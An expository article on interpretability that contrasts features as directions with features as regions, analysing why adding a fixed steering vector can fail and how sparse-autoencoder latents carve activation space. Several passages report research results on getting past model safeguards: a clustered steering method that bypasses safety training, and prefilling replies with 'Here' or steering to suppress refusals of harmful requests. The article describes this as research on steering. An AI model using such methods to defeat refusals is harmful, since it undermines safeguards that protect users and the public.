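# Features as Directions and Features as Regions: Why Adding a Vector Can Fail and What to Do Instead

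## What does it mean to call a feature a direction or a region?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for features, which are concepts or properties of the input (such as a language, a mood, or a particular bridge) that can be recovered from the network's internal numbers. We can treat those numbers as coordinates, so that each internal state is a point in a space with many dimensions. On one account, a feature is a direction in this space, and the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along it. On another, a feature is a region, and the concept is present when the point falls inside it. The difference matters for steering, a popular way to control a language model by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs, because adding a vector makes obvious sense if a feature is a direction but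 less obvious sense if it is a region.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these lists in sequence. An activation, written x = (x₁, …, x_d), is the list that the network computes for one token (or, in a vision model, one image) at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the length of the list, d, is 1,600 (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, *Activation Addition*). Two-dimensional pictures are therefore a simplification, but the definitions below hold for any d.

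Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose layers communicate by adding to a shared vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

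Different layers can write to different parts of this space without disturbing one another, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates aren't special. If the whole stream is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept like "French" or "angry" to line up with any single coordinate, so anyone looking for one in the residual stream has to consider directions in general.

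### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between word vectors could capture relationships between words. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". How well this pattern holds depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

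For modern networks the idea goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* put it in terms of features corresponding to directions in activation space. Two years later Chris Olah, one of its authors, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording ran together two different ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the linear behaviour mattered far more. It comes down to two working claims, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state compactly. Concepts combine by addition of their vectors, and the size of a concept's vector expresses the concept's intensity. In symbols,

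x ≈ b + f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …

where W₁, W₂ and so on are fixed vectors, one per concept, each f is the strength of its concept in this input, and b is a constant offset. The activation for an angry French sentence contains the French vector plus the anger vector, and a furious sentence contains more of the anger vector.

Neither claim is trivially true. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", so a network that tells the two sentences apart needs something beyond a plain sum. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys mechanisms that might supply it. Scaling has exceptions too. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, where the position along a direction holds a quantity such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which represents a different angle rather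 than a stronger version of the same one, and doubling 0.6 gives 1.2, which is not the cosine of any angle.

If features need not be one-dimensional, they can also include arrangements that no single direction captures. For example, GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, according to the survey by Lee and colleagues. Both of Olah's claims can still hold here if the whole circle shrinks toward the origin as the concept weakens. Each day then has its own ray, with the angle determining the day and the distance from the origin determining its strength. From here on, "directional feature" means only a concept whose strength is the activation's component along one fixed direction.

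The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all features are linear, and researchers have produced counterexamples to it, among them a recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric shells. The weak version holds only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues fairly object that almost nothing could refute the weak version, since any failure can count as one of the other features. They want each claim tied to a single model, layer, feature and dataset. A case they cite shows why the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that apply a weighted sum to an activation) on a transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% on the same network. An experimenter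 who tested only black against white would have reported a nonlinear representation.

Considerable evidence supports the weak version. Probes work for many concepts, steering often works, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active units out of many, find units that people can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, which seems about right.

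### A score or a set

A directional feature comes with a score. Choose a vector w and compute

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d.

If w has length one, the score is the component of x along w. A higher score means the concept is stronger, and the definition sets no upper limit on the score.

The vector used to read a concept from an activation may differ from the vector used to add that concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that these are different kinds of object, although both are stored as lists of numbers. Suppose the reading vector w and the added vector v are both (1, 1). If we double every first coordinate and adjust the rest of the network to keep its outputs the same, v becomes (2, 1), but w must become (½, 1) to give the same scores for the same inputs. The two vectors now point in different directions, although the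 model computes the same outputs as before. Whether w and v are "the same direction" therefore depends on the choice of coordinates and how we measure angles in them.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation, where the network embeds features by adding vectors, and linear accessibility, where a weighted sum is enough to read them back. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. If only k of m possible features are active at once, classical results show that about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough to store them, provided the readout may be nonlinear.

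A regional feature is defined by a set R of points. The concept is present when x lies in R and absent otherwise. One can grade membership, for instance by distance from the middle of R, but this measures position relative to a place rather than a score along a direction. The kind of set matters, above all whether it is bounded, meaning that some circle (in higher dimensions, a sphere) encloses it.

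| Set | Example in the plane | Appearance | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | x₁ > 2 | everything to the right of a vertical line | no |
| Cone | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, without the origin | a quarter of the plane | no |
| Ball | (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² ≤ 1 | a disc of radius 1 centred on (3, 0) | yes |
| Polytope | 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 | a square | this one is; without the condition x₁ ≤ 4 it is an endless strip |
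| Manifold | x₁² + x₂² = 9 | a circle, without its interior | this one is; a straight line is not |

A halfspace is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. A cone contains every positive multiple of each of its points, so moving directly away from the origin from any point in the cone never leaves it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies cones to truth in language models. It takes several perpendicular vectors v₁, …, v_k, each of which exhibits truth properties, and forms all the sums λ₁v₁ + … + λ_kv_k with no negative coefficient. The points of this cone are vectors that one might add to an activation, all meant to strengthen the same behaviour, and activations for true statements need not fill it.

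A ball is a simplified picture of a cluster, which is a group of activations that lie close together. The centre of a cluster is its centroid, the mean of its activations. Real clusters are rarely round and rarely have an edge. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models the activations of two open language models as a collection of Gaussians, and assigns each activation to clusters by probability. The density of each Gaussian falls with distance from its centroid.

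Cognitive science had a regional theory of concepts well before this. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which natural categories are convex regions. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.) The prototype is the region's centroid, and examples closer to it are more typical. Regions can also be built from prototypes. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into convex cells. The outer cells are unbounded, and with only two prototypes each cell is a halfspace. A cluster defined as the points nearer to its centroid than to any other may therefore be unbounded, unlike one defined as the points within distance 1 of its centroid.

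Polytopes are intersections of halfspaces, and many networks create them through their ReLUs. A ReLU is a common kind of unit that passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore has a flat boundary between "on" and "off" in the space of its layer's inputs, and many such boundaries cut the space into convex pieces, some of them unbounded. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed these pieces, or groups of neighbouring ones, as the natural units of meaning. A reader of their post objected that transformers rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before passing it to a layer, which ought to favour directions, since rescaling could move a point out of its polytope. Black and colleagues thought the objection reasonable, and added that if every boundary passed through the origin,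 all the polytopes would be unbounded and would in effect be directions, or cones in the vocabulary used here.

A concept's activations may lie on or near a manifold, a low-dimensional curved surface such as the circle of weekdays or the spiral that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in addition problems. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that many concepts have this structure. The circle is bounded but not convex, so the average of points on it may not lie on it. For example, the midpoint between two opposite days is the centre of the circle, where no day lies.

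### Adding a vector

Additive steering replaces each activation x at a chosen layer with

x + αv,

where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. The network then carries on from the altered activation. The linear representation hypothesis is what licenses the operation, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes: if concepts combine by addition and size expresses intensity, adding αv should add α units of the concept and leave the others alone.

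Turner and colleagues got v by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In one experiment, they contrasted "weddings" with a blank prompt in GPT-2-XL, then had the model continue a sentence about going up to a friend. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of 200 continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. The experiment used only one topic and one opening sentence, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

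The usual recipe averages over many examples:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

The subtraction matters because activations are not centred on the origin. They all share a large offset, as Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Suppose ordinary text averages (10, 0) and fantasy stories average (10, 1). The raw fantasy mean points almost entirely along the offset, and only the difference, (0, 1), isolates fantasy. Jorgensen and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-2-XL, where the raw means for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed most strongly to the same words ("unthinkable", "enormous", "massive"). After they subtracted the mean of general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science-fiction vector to "interstellar".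 In GPT-J-6B, they used such vectors to trigger simple tasks like naming a country's capital. Subtracting the mean raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one middle layer, though it did not help at every layer.

Geometrically, v is an arrow from the mean of the "without" group to the mean of the "with" group, so adding it at α = 1 moves the first mean exactly onto the second. The shapes of the groups don't affect v, so two tight balls give the same v as two long streaks with the same means. A replacement intervention instead overwrites all or part of x with a chosen value, so the overwritten part ends up in the same place wherever it started.

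### Where the descriptions overlap

Applying a threshold t to a score w·x defines a region, the halfspace w·x > t, so every directional feature with a cutoff is also a regional one. But the halfspace alone is a much weaker finding than the direction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a feature weakly linear if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. Its stricter definition requires a weighted sum (plus a constant) to recover the feature's value to within a small error on every input. A network can read off two strictly linear features with two neurons and then represent "both" or "either" just as cleanly. Features that are only weakly linear don't guarantee this. Suppose scores range from 1 to 50 on inputs that have a feature and from −50 to 0 on inputs that lack it. A later unit that adds two such scores could get 2 from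 an input that barely has both features and 49 from an input that has one strongly and lacks the other.

The overlap runs the other way as well, because a region has directions inside it. Shafran and colleagues write an activation in a given cluster as

x = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the centroid, the columns of W are a few directions along which the cluster spreads, and z gives the position along each. One cluster in Llama-3.1-8B gathers occurrences of the word "National". Moving an activation toward its centroid promotes continuations like "Association", "Museum" and "Championship". Adding one of its internal directions promotes "League" and "Football", and adding another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". The team treats the two parts differently on purpose. A centroid is a location, so they move toward it; an internal direction is a displacement, so they add it. Something similar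 holds for polytopes. Inside any one of them a ReLU network applies a single linear map plus a constant, and there, as Black and colleagues put it, the direction view and the polytope view are identical.

So the question of what a feature "really" is will often have no answer, even when a probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a concept is linearly decodable from the claim that the rest of the network uses that linear representation to produce its output. A successful probe supports only the first claim. An intervention can tell the descriptions apart if they predict different results for it. Suppose we use the halfspace and the disc from the table and steer from the origin along v = (1, 0). At α = 3 the activation is inside both, so both descriptions predict that the concept will appear. At α = 10 it is still in the halfspace but well outside the disc, so only the halfspace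 description predicts that the concept will appear.

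## Why can one fixed vector not carry every activation into a bounded region?

Additive steering adds the same vector to thousands of different activations. Whether this can work depends on how spread out the activations are compared with the region they have to reach. For example, suppose an activation is a single number, a concept is present when that number is between 4 and 6, and three inputs start at −3, 0 and 3. The first needs a shift of 7 to 9, the second a shift of 4 to 6, and the third a shift of 1 to 3. These ranges don't overlap, so no single shift works for even two of the inputs, because their starting points are at least 3 apart and the interval is only 2 wide.

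Now suppose the concept is present at every value from 4 upward. A shift of 7 moves the three inputs to 4, 7 and 10, so all of them have the concept. Any larger shift would also work.

### The translation condition

Take a region R and a single activation s. The vectors that carry s into R are the differences r − s, for all points r in R. Together they form a set written R − s, which is a copy of R slid by −s. A vector v works for a whole set S of activations exactly when it belongs to every one of these copies:

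v ∈ ⋂ (R − s), taken over all s in S.

If this intersection is empty, no direction and no strength will work. Tuning α then only changes which activations miss.

Adding v to every activation in S moves the whole set without turning or shrinking it. No v can therefore move S into R if R is narrower than S in any direction, where the width of a set along a unit vector u is the gap between the largest and smallest values of u·x over the set. Finding two activations in S that are further apart than any two points of R is enough to show that R is too narrow. S may not fit even if R is wide enough in every direction. For example, a triangle and the same triangle rotated by 180 degrees have equal widths in every direction, but neither fits inside the other without being turned.

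The usual steering vector, the difference between two means, makes no allowance for spread. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one cloud of points onto another at the least total cost, shows what it leaves out. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give the cheapest map between two Gaussian clouds with means m₁ and m₂, where the cost of moving a point is the squared distance it travels:

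T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁).

The matrix A stretches or squeezes the first cloud into the shape of the second. If the clouds have the same covariance, meaning the same spread and the same correlations between coordinates, A is the identity and the map is x + (m₂ − m₁), which is ordinary difference-of-means steering. Otherwise, a shift can match the means but not the covariances. In the one-dimensional example, the map 5 + x/3 succeeds because it moves the points closer together, which a shift cannot do. It takes −3, 0 and 3 to 4, 5 and 6.

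A translation can match the means of two groups of activations without moving each activation to where the target activations are. The limit on fixed vectors is therefore consistent with an earlier theorem about steering. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) and proves that the best one for steering, in the least-squares sense, need only be a translation by the difference of means. The theorem only requires the map to match the two groups' means, and a translation is the least disruptive way to do that.

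One response is to use several vectors. Abdullaev and colleagues sort the source and target activations into clusters, match the clusters by optimal transport, and shift each activation by a blend of the cluster-to-cluster shifts, weighted by how near it is to each source cluster. On the line, shifts of 8, 5 and 2 would bring all three inputs to the middle of the interval. Each vector then applies to activations that are less spread out, but the remaining spread within a cluster is still a problem if the target is narrow enough. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) studies the same kind of clustered map in quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision.

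In tests on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, Abdullaev and colleagues found that their method got past safety training more often than single-vector baselines. Their plots of clusters in two of the models are weaker evidence, since k-means clustering will divide any cloud of points into the requested number of pieces. The harmful instructions within a cluster had recognisable themes, which is more telling than the plots.

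### Regions that tolerate a strong push

The halfspace in the first example tolerated a shift of 800, and the interval did not. For convex regions, the general notion behind this difference is the recession cone: the set of directions in which one can travel forever from any point of the region without leaving it. For the halfspace x₁ > 2, these are all the directions (d₁, d₂) with d₁ ≥ 0. For the quarter-plane x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, the recession cone is the quarter-plane itself. For a disc or a square it contains only the zero vector. (A curved target such as the circle of weekdays isn't convex, so the criterion below doesn't cover it.)

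Suppose that d lies in the interior of the recession cone, so that directions tilted slightly away from d belong to the cone too. Then a strong enough push along d brings any bounded set of activations into R, and a stronger push keeps it there. To see why, pick any point r in R and write

s + αd = r + α(d + (s − r)/α).

As α grows, (s − r)/α shrinks toward zero and the bracketed vector approaches d. Once it is close enough to d, it lies in the recession cone, so moving from r in that direction never leaves R. If every activation is within a distance B of r, and every vector within a distance ρ of d is in the cone, then α = B/ρ is enough. In the quarter-plane with d = (1, 1) and r at the origin, ρ is 1, so a strength of 5 moves every activation within 5 of the origin into the quarter-plane.

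It matters that d is in the interior of the recession cone, because pushing harder can bring every activation into the region only if the region keeps widening in the direction of the push. The strip x₁ ≥ 2, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 is unbounded, but its recession cone is a single ray pointing right, which has no interior. An activation at (0, 3) keeps x₂ = 3 however far we push it to the right, so it never enters the strip.

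Adding αv moves any activation out of a bounded region if the strength α is large enough. An activation stays inside for a range of strengths no longer than the region's diameter divided by the length of v, and different activations have different ranges. On the line, with v = 1, the input that starts at 0 is inside the interval from α = 4 to α = 6. The input that starts at −3 doesn't enter until α = 7, so no single strength puts both inside.

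Language models do overshoot, but this alone doesn't show that their features are bounded. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which each possible next token's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. They proved that the probability of almost every token rises to a single peak and then falls, and that the peak's position varies with the context. They also observed such peaks in real language models with a few million to several billion parameters. Yet the simplified model has no bounded regions. The activations for which a given token scores highest form a cone, and steering leaves it because some other token's score rises faster along v, which means that v isn't in the cone's recession cone.

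Whole concepts behaved differently from single tokens. In the simplified model, the average probability of the target concept's tokens rises steadily and then levels off. A judge model's scores for "evil", "joy" and "depression" in steered text mostly followed the same curve, with exceptions where the output had degenerated into punctuation. But prediction error on ordinary text rose as soon as steering moved away from zero in either direction. So a concept may persist indefinitely along v, while the competent text expressing it that users want does not.

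At extreme strengths, the network's own rescaling makes different activations nearly identical. Adding 100·(1, 0) to the activation (3, 4) gives (103, 4), and adding it to (−3, 2) gives (97, 2). After rescaling to length one, both are very close to (1, 0). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that if we steer every token position, the next-token scores converge, as α grows, to values that depend on v and no longer on the prompt. The vector then works for every prompt or for none. For "joy", the most likely next tokens at a strength of 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". That vector does lead every prompt to joyful words, but only because the prompt no longer affects the output.

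### The same problem in 4,096 dimensions

At moderate strengths the spread remains, and in high dimensions it can be very large. Suppose the source activations form a round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The squared distance from an activation to the mean is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1, so a typical activation lies about √4096 = 64 from the mean, and almost all lie between 62 and 66 from it.

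Suppose the target region is a ball of radius 35 whose centre is 48 from the source mean. If a cluster centred at the same point as the ball had a standard deviation of ½ in each dimension, its members would lie about 32 from that point, so the ball would contain nearly all of them.

Before steering, a typical source activation is √(48² + 64²) = 80 from the centre of the ball. The best fixed vector has length 48 and moves the source mean exactly onto that centre. The activations are then still about 64 from the centre, and the chance that any given one lands in the target, within 35 of the centre, is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

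Choosing the strength separately for each input barely helps. The best strength cancels the activation's deviation along v, which is only one of 4,096 dimensions. The deviations in the other 4,095 remain, so the activation is still √4095 ≈ 63.99 from the centre. To do better, a method has to move different activations in different directions. Interpolation does this by moving each activation toward the centre, and moving it 57% of the way leaves it about 34 away.

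A much smaller difference in spread can also separate the two groups. If the target cluster had a standard deviation of 0.9, its members would lie about 57.6 from the centroid, and those distances would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The shifted sources, at 64, would be about ten of these standard deviations too far out. In one dimension, two clouds with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 would overlap almost completely.

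Real activations don't spread equally in all directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined what each layer of a Llama model adds to its 4,096-dimensional residual stream, over 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. A given layer's contributions clustered in about 500 to 800 dimensions. If the sources in the example had a standard deviation of 1 in 650 dimensions and no spread in the rest, they would lie only about 25 from their mean, and one vector would bring nearly all of them into the ball. But if the example's total variance were concentrated in those 650 dimensions, the typical distance would still be 64. The result depends on how the sources' total variance compares with the size of the target, which can't be determined from the number of dimensions alone.

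### When one vector is enough

One fixed vector can work if the sources are already tightly grouped. With a standard deviation of ½, the sources in the example would lie 32 from their mean, and the shift of 48 would put practically all of them in the ball. In the extreme case of a single activation, some vector will always carry it into the region. The wedding experiment by Turner and colleagues used a single opening sentence, so the vector had to move only a few starting points. The same vector could fail on a wider range of prompts, which may be one reason steering vectors are unreliable.

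The argument also weakens if later layers depend on only a few dimensions. Suppose the concept is present whenever one coordinate is within 1 of its target value, regardless of the other 4,095. Aligning the means then succeeds for 68% of the activations, the share of a Gaussian within one standard deviation of its mean. If v points along that coordinate, choosing the strength for each input raises the success rate to 100%. With fixed strength, the rate falls to 47% if two coordinates must both be within 1 of their targets, and to 2% if ten must be.

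There is some evidence that networks are in this situation. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) took an intermediate activation from which the model predicts well, ran altered versions of it through the remaining layers, and studied which versions still give a low loss. Near the original activation, these versions approximately form a tube, thin in the directions to which the output is sensitive and thick in the others. The tube's half-width along a direction is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ measures how sharply the output distribution responds to movement in that direction. If λ is a hundred times smaller in one direction than in another, the activation can therefore move ten times as far in that direction.

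Mudarisov and colleagues found that, at almost every layer, nudges in the sensitive directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more than nudges of equal size in other directions. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions in the stream. For the translation condition, this means that R is wide in most directions, so only the spread of S along the few thin ones can keep a fixed vector from carrying all of S into R.

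However, these measurements only describe how small changes around one state affect one predicted token, whereas steering makes large changes and has to work in many contexts. If the sensitive directions differ between contexts, a region that works for all of them could be thin in many more directions than any single measurement suggests.

Moving activations part of the way may also be enough. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the fixed vector reduced each activation's distance from the centre from 80 to 64, which could have a visible effect if the behaviour depends smoothly on distance. The vector also doesn't need to carry every token's activation into the region. Each word a model generates becomes part of its input, so one changed word early in a reply can redirect the rest.

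Forcing the first word of a reply can prevent most refusals without any steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) gave chat models 572 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with "Here". For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the share of replies without a refusal rose from 16% to 96%, close to the 98% achieved by steering. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may overstate the effect of both methods. One model, trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, still refused every request after the forced word, but steering prevented refusals in 91% of cases, so a changed first word can't fully explain how steering works.

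### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

The main result of Mishra and colleagues concerns a different target set, the activations that a model produces from a prompt without an added vector. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that a shifted activation has probability zero of landing exactly on another of these points.

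The proof extends one in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. If the network's components are smooth enough, each activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights θ, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so if even one choice of weights separates the two prompts, the weights that give them the same activation have no volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and this remains true after a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

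For steering, Mishra and colleagues replace that distance with

g(θ) = ‖x(θ) + v(θ) − x′(θ)‖²,

where x is the activation to be steered and x′ is the natural activation of some other prompt. The vector v is a difference of means computed from the model's own activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. They then construct weights for which g is above zero, and the rest of the argument goes through. They prove the same for a random vector. Someone who knows both prompts could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the match almost surely breaks at the next.

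"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU (ReLU doesn't qualify) and at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. It also assumes that the contrast prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt on one side. Prompts in a chat format usually open with the same marker, so they break the last condition as worded. The proof seems to work under a weaker condition, because a token shared by both sides cancels in the difference of means.

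The proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that actual models use floating-point numbers of finite precision. Tests suggest that finite precision makes little practical difference to whether prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons across six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found none in Llama-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

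Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered ten prompts away from refusal and ten toward an "evil" persona. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and repeats the process at each later position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they instead picked the token with the nearest activation at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and running that prompt produced unsteered behaviour. In the Llama model, this was still true at high steering strengths. The vector had moved the activations a long way without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt of the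 same length.

Longer prompts did no better at reproducing the steered activations. The team placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. In a smaller test, the team told the same model to copy out a steered reply. It copied the reply word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

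The copying test shows that an exact match can matter very little. The same text can come from different activations, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's stronger statement that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. The theorem also doesn't establish how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. It holds for a vector too short to change a single word as well as for one that breaks the model, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. It doesn't show whether steering reaches a concept's region either, because any region with an interior contains infinitely many points that no prompt produces. It does support their practical warning that successful steering is poor evidence that someone who can only type prompts could get the same behaviour.

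The centroids that Shafran and colleagues steer toward need not be activations the model ever produces. The mean of several different natural activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the theorem's reasoning should also show that this mean almost surely matches no prompt's activation. The same should hold for a point partway between an activation and a centroid. Mishra and colleagues prove the theorem only for adding a vector, but their proof method doesn't seem to depend on addition.

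A centroid can still be much closer to natural activations, by plain distance, than a shifted point is. In the 4,096-dimensional example, two typical members of the target cluster are about 45 apart, and each is about 32 from the centroid. A source activation shifted by the best fixed vector is about 72 from a typical member, which puts it well outside the cluster. The comparison could come out differently for a network that reads only a few of the dimensions.

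## What region does a sparse autoencoder feature mark out?

Additive steering suits halfspaces but not bounded regions, so it matters which kind of region a feature occupies. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found the feature, we can work out which kind it occupies from the SAE's weights. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger model, and its units are called latents. One latent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could use it to make Claude talk incessantly about the bridge, as Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) recall in *SplInterp*.

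### From an activation to its reconstruction

Each latent has an encoder vector w, a bias b (a constant) and a decoder vector v. The encoder first computes a score for every latent:

s = w·x + b.

A threshold rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The number that remains, z, is the latent's strength, and the latent is active if z is above zero. Finally, the decoder adds up the decoder vectors in proportion to these strengths:

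x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …,

where c is a constant offset. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of concepts. Training adjusts the vectors and constants so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while few latents are active.

Suppose an SAE on two-dimensional activations has c = 0 and a latent with w = (1, 1), b = −1 and v = (0.96, 0.28). At x = (3, 1), the latent's score is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. If all the other latents are off, the reconstruction is 3v = (2.88, 0.84), which is 0.2 away from x. The encoder vector w and the decoder vector v point in different directions, and the architecture doesn't force them to match.

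SAEs differ mainly in the threshold rule. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the common rules. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a penalty during training discourages large ones. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold θ, which the SAE learns separately for each latent. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores for each activation. BatchTopK, the variant the paper introduces, keeps the highest scores across a batch of activations, so some activations get more latents than others. After training, it replaces the comparison across the batch with one fixed threshold for all latents.

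### Halfspaces, and regions in several pieces

A ReLU latent is active on the halfspace w·x + b > 0, which is x₁ + x₂ > 1 in the example. A JumpReLU latent is active on the halfspace w·x + b > θ, and a BatchTopK latent is also active on a halfspace after training. Each is a directional feature with a cutoff, because its score keeps rising as the activation moves further past the boundary.

A TopK latent has to be among the K highest scorers as well, and in most versions its score must also be positive. Its region is what remains of the halfspace after we remove every point where K or more other latents score higher. What remains can be in several pieces. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an example in which the activation is a single number x, K is 2, and three latents have the scores

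s₁ = 1, s₂ = x + 2, s₃ = −x + 2.

At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so latent 1 is off. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so latent 1 is on at both points. Its region is every x below −1 or above 1.

Competition can also make a TopK latent's region bounded, which a single ReLU latent's region never is. For example, if K is 1 and three latents have scores 1, x and −x, the first is active only when x is between −1 and 1.

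Biases also affect the region's shape. If every bias is zero, doubling an activation doubles every score, which changes neither the signs nor the ranking. The same ReLU or TopK latents therefore stay active along the whole ray from the origin through that activation, and the set of points with a given combination of active latents is a cone. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) proves this for ReLU encoders and describes the corresponding cones for TopK. Many SAEs subtract a constant vector from x before encoding it, which moves the tip of the cones from the origin to that vector. The region where a JumpReLU latent with a positive threshold θ is active isn't a cone even if the latent's bias is zero, because shrinking the activation far enough always takes the score below θ.

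### TopK cells as power diagrams

We can divide the space into cells according to which K latents have the highest scores. With six latents and K = 2, there are 15 possible pairs and so at most 15 cells. Each latent's region is the union of the cells for the five pairs that include it. (Requiring positive scores would trim these regions further.) Each cell is convex because it is an intersection of halfspaces of the form sᵢ > sⱼ, but a latent's whole region need not be convex.

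Budd and colleagues identify exactly which divisions of space can arise this way. A power diagram is a map of the nearest prototype in which each prototype has a head start. A point x belongs to the prototype μᵢ with the smallest value of

‖x − μᵢ‖² − aᵢ,

where the weight aᵢ is the size of the head start. In a K-th-order power diagram, each cell instead contains the points that share the same K nearest prototypes by this measure. To see the connection with TopK, set μᵢ = wᵢ and aᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Multiplying out the square gives

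‖x − wᵢ‖² − aᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the K highest scores belong to the K nearest prototypes. Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of any TopK SAE form a K-th-order power diagram, and that every such diagram can be produced by some TopK SAE.

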